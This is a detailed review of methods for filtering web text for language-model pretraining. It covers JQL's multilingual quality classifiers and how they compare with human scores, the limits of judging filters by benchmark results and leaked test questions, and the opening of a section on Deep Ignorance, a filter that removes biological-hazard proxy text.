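JQL (pronounced "jackal") is a project in which several German research institutes built filters for web text in 35 European languages. In 2025, as part of this project, people scored a sample of the pages that Llama had scored for FineWeb-Edu. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of twelve open-weight models with the human scores in *Judging Quality Across Languages*. They then distilled three of the best models into fast classifiers and trained new language models on the text that the classifiers selected.

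### 511 pages and fifteen annotators

The team took 511 English pages: 100 for each of Llama's scores from 0 to 4, and the only 11 available with a 5. Fifteen annotators used FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt as their guidelines. In a pilot, some partly misunderstood the task despite the written guidelines, so the team held a training session before the main study. Three annotators then scored each page independently. The team used the majority score, or the average where there was no clear majority.

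At least two of the three annotators gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because three people scoring at random, in the proportions of the final human scores, would reach a majority on about 62% of pages. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is more informative. It was at most one point on just over 60% of pages, but three points or more on 14%. Ali and colleagues examined the pages with the widest disagreement and concluded that the educational value of those pages is highly subjective.

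People were clearly stricter than Llama.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, by Llama's score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| Pages, by the human score | 186 | 100 | 106 | 104 | 13 | 2 |

The human scores average 1.34 and Llama's average 2.06, a gap of 0.72 points. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found a similar gap of 0.77 with three students. Both studies sampled evenly across Llama's scores, which exaggerates the gap. At FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, Llama would keep 211 of these pages and people would keep 119. Even if Llama's 211 included all 119, its precision on this sample would be only 56%.

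Llama and the human scorers disagree most at the top of the scale, where Llama gave 111 pages a 4 or a 5 and people gave 15 pages those scores. Projects such as DAiSy that aim for high scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier therefore depend on the part of the scale that human scores support least.

### Larger models were not always better judges

The team translated the pages into the 35 languages and gave them to the twelve models. The prompt and the models' answers were in English, so the test measured how well the models could read each language, regardless of whether they could write it. Each model scored each page three times, and the team combined the three scores the same way it had combined the human scores. The table gives averages over the languages. The last column is the share of pages for which a model produced no valid score in three attempts.

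| Model (parameters in billions) | Spearman | F1 | No valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (27) | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.684 | 0.301 | 0% |
| Gemma-2 (9) | 0.682 | 0.237 | 0.4% |
| Mistral-3.1 (24) | 0.680 | 0.277 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 0.655 | 0.257 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32) | 0.645 | 0.258 | 0% |
| Gemma-2 (27) | 0.640 | 0.207 | 0.2% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 0.630 | 0.307 | 0.1% |
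| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 0.626 | 0.125 | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 0.617 | 0.093 | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (14) | 0.588 | 0.233 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 0.462 | 0.111 | 50.5% |

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did far worse than the rest. It failed to score half the pages, and the correlation between its scores and human scores ranged from 0.26 in Irish to 0.62 in Portuguese. Ali and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain minimum size for this task unless it is trained specifically for it.

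Above that minimum, larger models did not consistently do better. The smaller Gemma-2 beat the larger one, and among the Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter model came first and the 14-billion one last. *Essential-Web v1.0* found the same order for the Qwen models (32, 72, then 14 billion) on a different labelling task, with other models' labels as the standard. Two tests aren't conclusive, but their agreement makes it less likely that the order is due to one particular set of pages.

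Ali and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as the exception to otherwise steady results across languages, with correlations from 0.62 in Armenian to 0.71 in Serbian. But their detailed results show that Qwen-2.5-7B varied just as much, from 0.56 in Irish to 0.67 in Slovak. Llama-3.3-70B stayed between 0.66 and 0.70.

The top four models are too close to rank with confidence. With 511 pages, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.74, and translating the same pages into 35 languages does little to narrow it. All twelve models, even Llama-3.2-3B, passed the team's significance tests, but those tests only rule out a correlation of zero.

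### Right order, wrong scores

Gemma-3-27B ranked the pages best, but only one model had a lower F1, averaged over the six possible scores. Gemma's scores were too high in a fairly regular way, which lowered its F1 but mostly preserved the ranking. On the English originals, it never gave a 0, although people gave 186 zeros. It most often gave a 1 where people gave a 0, a 3 where they gave a 2, and a 4 where they gave a 3, although it also most often gave a 3 where they gave a 1.

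This matters for a filter. Suppose two models score ten pages, and the lenient one always gives one point more than the strict one.

| Page | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The models never give a page the same score, so if one model's scores are treated as correct, the other has an F1 of zero. Their Spearman correlation is still 1, because they rank the pages in the same order. A threshold of 3 keeps three pages under the strict model and five under the lenient one. If the builder instead keeps each model's top 30%, both selections contain pages A, B and C.

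Real models differ in the same way, though less neatly. The next table shows the results of applying a threshold to the scores from the three models that Ali and colleagues chose for distillation. A page counts as good if people gave it at least a 3. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages for the English pages.

| Model | Threshold | Pages kept | Good pages among them | Precision | Recall |
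|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 316 | 118 | 37% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 196 | 100 | 51% | 84% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 3 | 135 | 75 | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 132 | 73 | 55% | 61% |

When both models use a threshold of 3, Gemma keeps more than twice as many pages as Mistral. With Gemma's threshold raised to 4, the two perform almost identically. Gemma's low F1 is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness as a filter, provided that the threshold is chosen for Gemma and not copied from another model. Even at the better settings, people had scored nearly half of the kept pages below 3. Precision would probably be lower still on ordinary web text, which contains a smaller share of good pages.

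The averaged F1 is also a rough measure here, because it gives the two pages that people scored 5 the same weight as the 186 they scored 0. But a simpler count leads to the same conclusion. Gemma's score matched the human score on about 13% of the English pages, compared with 37% for Llama and 39% for Mistral.

### Percentile thresholds and a vote of three

Ali and colleagues replaced fixed thresholds with percentiles. For the 0.7 percentile, a builder finds the score that 70% of documents fall below and keeps the documents above it. Percentiles work badly with whole-number scores, because many pages share the same score. In the example of ten pages, keeping exactly the best 40% would require an arbitrary choice between D and E. The distilled classifiers return decimals, so ties are rare.

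The models' scores differ in spread as well as in level, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would not have been enough. Llama placed more web pages at 3 or above than Mistral did, yet the classifier distilled from Llama gave lower scores on average than the one distilled from Mistral. Percentiles correct for both differences as long as the order of the documents holds.

JQL kept a document only if it passed the chosen percentile on all three classifiers, which were trained on scores from Gemma, Mistral and Llama. In Nemotron-CC, a high rank from one classifier was enough. JQL's rule keeps out pages that only one classifier overrates, but it also loses good pages that only one underrates.

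A vote cannot correct errors that all three models share. The three large models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with one another, and the distilled classifiers' scores had one of more than 0.87. The large models' correlation with human scores was lower, at 0.68 to 0.70. Noise in the human scores accounts for some of this difference. Shared preferences among the models would also produce a difference, and the vote would pass those preferences on to the corpus.

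A percentile threshold also fixes how much text the filter keeps, regardless of quality. If only a tenth of the pages in some language are worth keeping, the 0.7 percentile will still let many poor ones through. Idahl and colleagues labelled FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb, and compared six of its languages. They found that quality differed between the languages despite identical processing, and they recommend a separate threshold for each. In their data, educational value varied less between languages than commercial bias did, so a common percentile is easier to defend for JQL than for a filter against advertising.

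Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested filters by training billion-parameter models on the filtered text. For French, a classifier trained on many languages gave its full benefit only after the researchers adjusted the share of text kept or trained the classifier on harder negative examples.

### Small classifiers that ranked pages better than their teachers

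For distillation, Gemma, Mistral and Llama scored up to 500,000 pages in each language, about 14 million in all, which took about 24,500 GPU-hours on H100s. The team then trained a small network for each model on 500,000 of these pages, spread evenly over the languages. As with FineWeb-Edu, the network sits on top of a frozen embedding model. High-scoring pages are rare on the web, so the team oversampled them in the training data.

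These classifiers read up to 8,192 tokens, while FineWeb-Edu's reads at most 512. The longer window raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.07 on average, and by as much as 0.12 for languages such as Irish and Maltese. Evidently, much of the evidence about a page's value comes after its opening.

The best classifier, trained on Mistral's scores, reached an average Spearman correlation with human scores of about 0.74, compared with 0.68 for Mistral. The other two classifiers also did slightly better than the models they learned from. Part of the improvement comes from the classifiers' decimal scores, which separate pages the large model had scored equally. The rest may come from the classifiers averaging out random errors in the labels.

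Correlation rose from 0.62 with 10,000 labelled training pages to 0.73 with 50,000, but stayed at about 0.74 from 100,000 pages to 10 million. Systematic errors in the model labels could explain this plateau, and so could noise in the human scores, which limits how high any correlation can go. Ali and colleagues do not report how well the annotators' scores correlate with each other, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

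The classifiers also worked on languages absent from their training data. Classifiers trained on the 34 languages other than the one being tested had an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for those trained on the tested language. The finished classifiers did about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese as in the European languages.

Turki and colleagues filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Nordic languages. A model trained on the filtered text had a higher average benchmark score than one trained on text chosen by a French classifier. They can't say whether the Nordic classifier had learned a general sign of quality or only formatting that its examples of good text share across languages.

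Ali and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models in 13 languages, on 14 or 27 billion tokens each, to compare JQL's selection with FineWeb2 as released, which is filtered by rules. At the 0.6 percentile, JQL kept 4.8% more text than the rules, and the final benchmark results were 4.6% better. At the 0.7 percentile, it kept 15.8% less text, and the results were 7.2% better. Lithuanian and Ukrainian showed no clear improvement, although JQL kept considerably more text in both.

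These percentages are relative changes in the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, a smoother measure than accuracy. In Spanish, this probability stayed below about 10%, so a relative gain of 7% is less than one percentage point. Ali and colleagues used small, briefly trained models to compare datasets, and they warn that the absolute results don't predict how a fully trained model would perform.

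In a separate Spanish experiment, the Gemma and Llama classifiers each selected text alone, at the 0.7 percentile. The resulting models performed almost equally well, despite the large difference in F1 between Gemma and Llama. This supports judging annotator models by how well they rank documents when the filter uses percentiles. Both models did worse than one trained on text that had passed the vote, but the vote was a stricter filter because it required each document to pass three tests instead of one. A fairer comparison would have raised the percentile for the single classifiers until they kept the same amount of text as the vote.

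### How the sample and the translations affect the result

Sampling evenly across Llama's scores gave the study enough good pages to work with, but it probably raised the correlations. Ranking pages is easier when they differ widely in quality. For a model whose errors are random, the ordinary correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true scores (how widely they spread) and e that of the errors. The human scores in the sample have a standard deviation of about 1.25. If the errors have the same spread, r is 0.71, about what the best models achieved. Suppose the scores of ordinary web pages, most of which are poor, have a standard deviation of only 0.8. With the same errors, r falls to 0.54. The figure of 0.8 is hypothetical and the formula doesn't apply exactly to Spearman correlations, but the effect has the same direction. To measure it, people would have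 to score a random sample of pages.

Comparisons between models are safer, because all twelve scored the same pages. The sample barely tests the top of the scale, since people gave only 15 pages a 4 or a 5. It is therefore little help in choosing a model to find the best 1% of the web.

The results for other languages depend on machine translation. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that labelling pages by hand in each language was not feasible, so they translated the labelled English pages. They used the commercial service DeepL for 22 languages and GPT-4o for the other 13, including Irish, Maltese and Armenian. They checked that each GPT-4o translation was in the right language and removed introductory remarks that GPT-4o had added, but these steps would not catch a mistranslated explanation. Each translation kept the human score given to its English original, so the roughly 17,500 scored documents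 they released are based on only 511 human judgements.

Translated pages also keep the subjects and structure of the English web, often in tidier prose than the original. A Polish forum thread or a Greek page about the local school system may be harder to judge than an English page translated into Polish or Greek. The steady results across languages are good evidence that the larger models can read those languages, but much weaker evidence that they can judge pages originally written in them.

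The annotators were colleagues of Ali et al., and some were members of the team. Most had degrees in computer science or a related field, with one each from mathematics, theoretical physics, and English and German studies. The prompt concerns teaching at school level, and schoolteachers might well have scored the documents differently. The joint training session made the annotators more consistent, but it also gave them one team's reading of the guidelines. A correlation of 0.70 therefore describes agreement with this group, though none of this means that the scores favour a particular model. Another group should score some of the same pages before anyone treats the result as general.

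### Newer small annotators, and who marked their work

Llama-3.2-3B failed, but *Essential-Web v1.0* and propella-1 show that small models can judge text, at least when the standard is a larger model. Essential AI trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a 32-billion-parameter one, which raised its kappa from 0.00 to 0.71. The smallest propella-1 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.729 on a combined measure of agreement, not far below the 4-billion-parameter version's 0.779. Small models apparently have trouble following a long scoring prompt they weren't trained on, and training on one fixed task removes most of that difficulty.

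People played very different parts in the three evaluations.

| Annotator | Source of the reference labels | Agreement with them |
|---|---|---|
| JQL's best distilled classifier (2025) | People, for 511 pages | Spearman 0.74 |
| Essential AI's distilled model (2025) | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 2,017 random pages | Kappa 0.71 |
| propella-1 with 4 billion parameters (2026) | Gemini 3 Pro, for 3,000 documents | Combined score 0.779 |

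The last column can't be used to rank the three because it contains different measures of different tasks. A reference made by models may also be easier for another model to match than one made by people. In JQL, the large models agreed considerably more with each other than with people.

People did contribute to one part of Essential AI's evaluation, by checking lists of web addresses, 42 for mathematics and 30 for programming, to confirm that at least 90% of the pages under each address were on the subject. The 32-billion-parameter model labelled only 0.5% of the crawl as mathematics, but this included 98.0% of the pages from the mathematics list. On a new sample, the distilled model's figure was 97.6%. These results are good evidence of recall for well-known mathematics sites, but they don't show how many of the other selected pages were about mathematics, and they don't test harder labels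 such as reasoning depth.

The labels from the 4-billion-parameter version of propella-1 matched Gemini 3 Pro's more closely than Gemini 3 Flash's did, but because its training labels also came from leading models, it may only have learned to reproduce their labelling patterns more closely. Idahl and colleagues also used it to examine Nemotron-CC, and found marketing pages and thin content even in the tier that Nemotron-CC rates as high quality. Without human labels, a reader can't tell how many of these cases are errors by Nemotron-CC's classifiers and how many by propella-1. Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether filtering data with propella-1's labels improves the models trained on it, which they call the most important next step.

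## Whether better trained models prove that a filter selects good text

Few of the filters described so far had much human scoring behind them. The usual evidence for a filter is a training run. Penedo and colleagues, for example, defended FineWeb-Edu with higher scores on MMLU and ARC. The argument for skipping human checks goes like this:

1. A model trained on the filtered text scores higher on benchmarks than one trained on the unfiltered text.
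2. It scores higher because the filtered text is better.
3. The filter therefore recognises good text.

Researchers call such a test downstream evaluation. It measures something model builders care about, and it doesn't depend on an annotator's taste. But a score can rise for reasons other than better text, and whether filtering raises it at all depends on the model's size and how long it trains.

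### What a classifier learns from good examples

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) studies a common way to build a filter without first scoring individual pages. The builder picks a small high-quality set, such as well-written answers to questions, and treats the raw web crawl as the low-quality set. The builder trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, using equal numbers of documents from each, then scores the whole crawl with it and keeps the documents most like the high-quality set. DCLM's classifier works this way. FineWeb-Edu's is trained to imitate Llama's scores instead, so the findings about how these classifiers select documents apply to it only in part.

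The team filtered RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, using several high-quality datasets. These included OpenOrca (three million instruction examples with answers from GPT models), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-rich documents) and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered data. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, so the first step of the argument held.

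They also measured how well each model predicted the high-quality set. As filtering became stricter, prediction improved at first and then got worse for every set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. If a filter works by finding more text like its good examples, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions too.

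The explanation lies in what an ideal classifier computes:

score(x) = H(x) / (H(x) + L(x))

H(x) is how common text like x is in the high-quality set, and L(x) is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose that explanatory articles make up 10% of the high-quality set and 8% of the crawl, while worked exercises make up 2% of the high-quality set and 0.1% of the crawl. The articles score 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or 0.56, and the exercises score 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or 0.95. A strict filter keeps the exercises and drops the articles, although articles are five times as common in the set it was meant to match. The score depends on how rare a kind of text is in the crawl as well as how common it is in the high-quality set.

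Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models predicted the top tenth steadily better and the bottom tenth much worse. Further training on the top tenth alone raised a larger model's ARC-Easy score, but further training on the whole set did not. The team also tried a method meant to reproduce the mix of the high-quality set. With OpenOrca as that set, the method produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but scored lower on the benchmark, so resemblance to the high-quality set can't have produced the gains. The team argues that the filter mainly removes bad text, including text that resembles the weaker part of the high-quality set.

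In one experiment, filtered text even beat the high-quality set. OpenOrca is too small to train on, so Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select the 20% of the crawl most like it as a new high-quality set. They trained a second classifier to recognise that set, then trained a model on the 1% it rated highest. This model reached an accuracy of 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the new set. They suggest that builders who spend heavily on gathering more good text might do better to filter what they have. That may be right, but the experiment compares a strict filter of the crawl with a loose one, so it doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully written text.

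### A test of quality that the classifier failed

The same paper proposes a stricter meaning for "better text", which it calls data-conditioning. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if

loss(trained on A, tested on B) ≤ loss(trained on B, tested on B)

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. In other words, a model that has only seen A predicts B at least as well as a model that trained on B. With perfect training and unlimited data this could not happen, because nothing would prepare a model for B better than B. When it does happen, A must be easier to learn from.

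To check whether the test works, the team damaged documents by shuffling their tokens and put more of them in some datasets than in others. Models trained on less damaged text usually predicted more damaged text better. This pattern did not hold when the team ran the test on slices of the crawl ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. Models trained on slices from the middle of the ranking predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5% did.

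This is a demanding test, and the selected text can fail it and still be good. A corpus of school lessons can be excellent without teaching a model to predict tweets, and FineWeb-Edu's perplexities fit this pattern. But the failure is evidence against treating the classifier's score as a general measure of quality, where a higher score is better for any purpose.

The OpenOrca classifier also learned to prefer short text, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. The preference disappeared only when the team used shorter web pages as the negative examples in training. Benchmark accuracy had still risen with the biased filter, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect the bias.

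### Topic mixes and leaked questions

A filter can raise a model's scores by changing the mix of subjects, even if it doesn't pick better pages within any subject. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the gain comes from this change. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections, using a classifier distilled mainly from Llama models. They then worked out the mix that each quality filter produces and drew random pages in the same proportions. They trained models with a billion parameters on each selection.

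| Selection | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 34.3 |
| Random pages, FineWeb-Edu's mix | 53.8 | 33.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1 | 33.4 |
| Random pages, DCLM's mix | 52.8 | 32.0 |

Copying the mix reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU. It reproduced only 35% of DCLM's average gain, so that classifier apparently depends more on choosing particular pages. Topic and format are related to quality, since an academic article is usually better written than a comment thread. But most of the benefit that people credit to Llama's judgement of individual pages would have come from knowing roughly what kind of page each was.

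The best mix also depends on the test. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that most helped MMLU, it contained far more science and technology. The mix for HellaSwag had more tutorials and more pages about homes, hobbies and fashion. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a family of small models, likewise compared two finished corpora and found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM gave better results on HellaSwag and another common-sense test.

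Quality filters can also raise scores by keeping the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French and English models, describes an experiment in which the team hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 FineWeb pages. DCLM's classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from a set of school mathematics problems in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank them high, as one would expect from a filter that rewards classroom material. A filter that keeps only the top 5% of a crawl makes any leaked question in that 5% about 20 times as common in the training data.

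The open model OLMo 2 was trained on text from DCLM. The Gaperon team found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% in its predecessor's. Some of these matches are meaningless, because questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?" are so common. All the models the team tested scored about 4 to 8 points higher on the matching questions, but those questions may be easier. Nobody has shown how much of any filter's gain comes from test questions in the training data.

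The problem persists with newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports leaks of 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA. It recomputes scores with every leaked example marked wrong. This understates the ability of a model that could have solved those examples anyway, but any gain that remains is hard to attribute to memorization.

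### The winner changes with the training run

In the examples so far, the filtered text produced the higher score, but that result can depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave the better model at one common learning rate (the size of the adjustments a model makes at each step of training), but the other version did at a slightly higher rate. Each dataset has its own best settings, so a comparison that uses the same settings for both to be fair can favour one by accident. Across 23 datasets, Wang and colleagues found that training small models at a very low learning rate ranked the datasets in almost the same order as training larger, fully tuned models, with a Spearman correlation above 0.95.

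Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, matters too. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that aggressive filtering could make a model worse on many tasks, and suggested that optimising hard for a stand-in for quality eventually harms quality itself. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared filters that kept 3%, 10%, 30% and all of a corpus. The strictest filter gave the best models when compute was low, but lighter filters overtook it as compute grew. Nait Saada and colleagues saw no clear trend of this kind after allowing for noise.

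Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether a filter helps at all when compute is not a constraint. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
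|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive the removal of duplicates and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% |

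They trained models of several sizes until the results stopped improving or their budget ran out, repeating the same text many times. Their main measure was the loss on three collections of cleaner text, one of them FineWeb-Edu. At 15 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text did worse than models trained on text from the first four filters, and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. At 330 million parameters and above, they did better than models trained on text from any of the five filters, after enough training. These larger models predicted FineWeb-Edu's pages better even though their training text was raw web text, most of it not in English.

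The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of 670 million tokens, or about 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, but training on them still gave worse results than training on the unfiltered pool. Benchmark results, including those on ARC-Easy, showed roughly the same pattern with more noise.

### Why junk did so little harm

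To find out how bad text has to be before it harms a model, the team added junk to the smallest sample. They used either random strings of letters or more web pages with their words shuffled, the latter in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample. Both kinds held back the smallest model. But after about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with every amount of shuffled pages except the largest than with the clean sample alone. Random strings mostly only slowed the models down, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

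Shuffled pages still contain information. In a scrambled sentence about the capital of France, for example, "France" and "Paris" remain close together. The only lasting harm was to predictions of a document's first token, where no earlier text shows whether the document is scrambled.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose training text contains several unrelated patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, and a model has room for only r of them. Its lowest possible error is

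unavoidable noise + the sum of σⱼ² for all j greater than r

If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, a model that can learn only two patterns has an extra error of 1, and a model that can learn all three has none. Without a filter, a small model learns junk in place of something useful, while a large model can learn both. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiments fit this explanation.

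### How much compute it takes

Unfiltered text needs much more training to overtake RefinedWeb as the pool grows. For models with a billion parameters, it needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

From these crossing points, the team estimated when the full 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb. They used the standard approximation

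operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

and two different assumptions about how long a model trains. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations (FLOPs). If the model reads the pool four times, that implies some 170 trillion parameters. The largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less, and FineWeb-Edu's main comparison used about 3.6 × 10²¹ per model. The estimate also stretches results from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain.

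Almost every project will therefore stay in the range where filtering helps, as the team says. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that repeating well-filtered text can beat a larger, loosely filtered corpus when compute is limited. Builders with very little text may be the exception. For the 10-billion-token sample, a billion-parameter model reached the crossing point with about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a sixth of the compute in one FineWeb-Edu run. Someone building a corpus in a language with few web pages could use that much compute, though the study tested only samples of the whole mixed crawl.

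The study also did not test filters like FineWeb-Edu's or JQL's. The five filters it tested were rules and fast, simple classifiers, and none used scores from a language model. It left out later stages of training, and its small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full crawl does. The study is strong evidence that a filter's value depends on compute, but much weaker evidence about where the crossing point lies for a particular language-model filter.

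### False text in good prose

Scrambled words are easy for a large model to set apart from normal text. A fluent page with a wrong fact is different, and Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model exactly that. Their appendix works out when a filter helps. Suppose a share P of the relevant passages is correct, and the filter keeps a share t of the correct ones and f of the false ones. Afterwards the correct share is

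P × t / (P × t + (1 − P) × f)

which is higher than P only if f is smaller than t. Say 90% of passages are correct. If a filter for educational style keeps 40% of both kinds, the share stays at 90%. If the false passages are more polished and it keeps 80% of them, the share falls to 82%. This is not far-fetched, given that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could lift pages over FineWeb-Edu's threshold by rewording them like an encyclopedia.

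The team argues that such text is rare. They collected web pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had the closed model GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it, and in medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. These results are reassuring for textbook facts, but they are weak evidence about subjects where people actively spread falsehoods. The team also does not report checking GPT-5 mini's labels against human judgements.

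### What a training run can check

A training run reduces billions of filtering decisions to a few scores, so very different labels can lead to similar scores. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers shared only 368 of their top 1,000 websites in a crawl that Su and colleagues examined, yet the models that Wettig and colleagues trained on each classifier's choice of pages averaged 54.2 and 55.1. We can't tell from those scores which classifier is right about a page on which they disagree. Errors on rare kinds of page are even harder to detect, because the average score will barely change if a filter wrongly drops every page of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

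Agreement with people is a poor guide to a filter's usefulness. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, 16 AI researchers and students judged whether 499 web pages would be good training text, with three judgements per page. The filter that asked a language model about each page agreed with them best. It ranked a good page above a bad one about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for both the best and the worst of the simple classifiers. But a billion-parameter model trained on its selection scored 28.5% on a set of benchmarks, while several of the simple classifiers gave more than 31%. Choosing the filter by human agreement would therefore have produced a worse model. The human votes are themselves an unreliable standard, because the researchers were guessing at usefulness and on average agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

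A good benchmark result therefore supports only the claim that this selection helped a model of this size, with this much training, on these tests. That is often enough for a builder who discards the labels after training. A researcher who wants to count the pages with some property also needs people to label a sample. So does anyone who applies the filter to a new field, where it may be less useful. In FineMed, a medical corpus that a later section describes, educational value was the weakest single filter.

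Builders can also make the training run more informative. The most useful addition is probably a control model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pages, with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered set. Any gain over this control must come from which pages the filter chose within each topic and format. Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate and searching for leaked test questions would rule out two more explanations for the gain.

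## Deep Ignorance, a filter that must not miss hazardous text

A filter meant to keep a model ignorant of a subject can miss far fewer pages than a filter for educational value, which can let through many poor pages before anyone notices because each one dilutes the corpus only slightly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute built a filter to keep an open-weight model from learning information that could serve as a proxy for biological-weapons risk.

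Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after a model has been trained, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by suppressing what it has learned. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this with a little further training (fine-tuning), and the developer can't recall the copies. A model that was never trained on the relevant text has no such knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

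Deep Ignorance used WMDP-Bio to decide which text was relevant. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test that subject experts wrote about dual-use biology (research with both peaceful and harmful applications). The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. Below, a target document is one that contains such knowledge.

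### The price of a missed document

Suppose a classifier gives a document a probability p of being a target. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of missing a target. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, where W is the cost of wrongly removing a harmless document. Removal is the better choice when

p > W / (W + M)

If a miss and a wrong removal are equally bad, the right threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it drops to 0.01. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the data for the last stage of training. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, which they may not be, that threshold would be right if a miss were about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal.

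Little is known about how much harm a missed document does. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, using filtering to try to keep the models from learning Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the models quickly became better at predicting Spanish. The effect may be weaker for biology, because a language is easier to learn from scattered examples than a body of specialist facts is.

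In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge instead, and also found filtering highly sensitive to label errors. But they could make a poor classifier filter effectively by lowering its threshold until it missed very little, if they then trained the model for long enough. *DETER*, a November 2026 paper on the same problem, still lists sensitivity to missed documents as an open question.

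### A list of terms, then a classifier

The pipeline starts with a list of technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B processed the WMDP-Bio papers one at a time and extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, it kept the terms it classified as relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology papers, the team kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in target papers, which left 6,178 terms.

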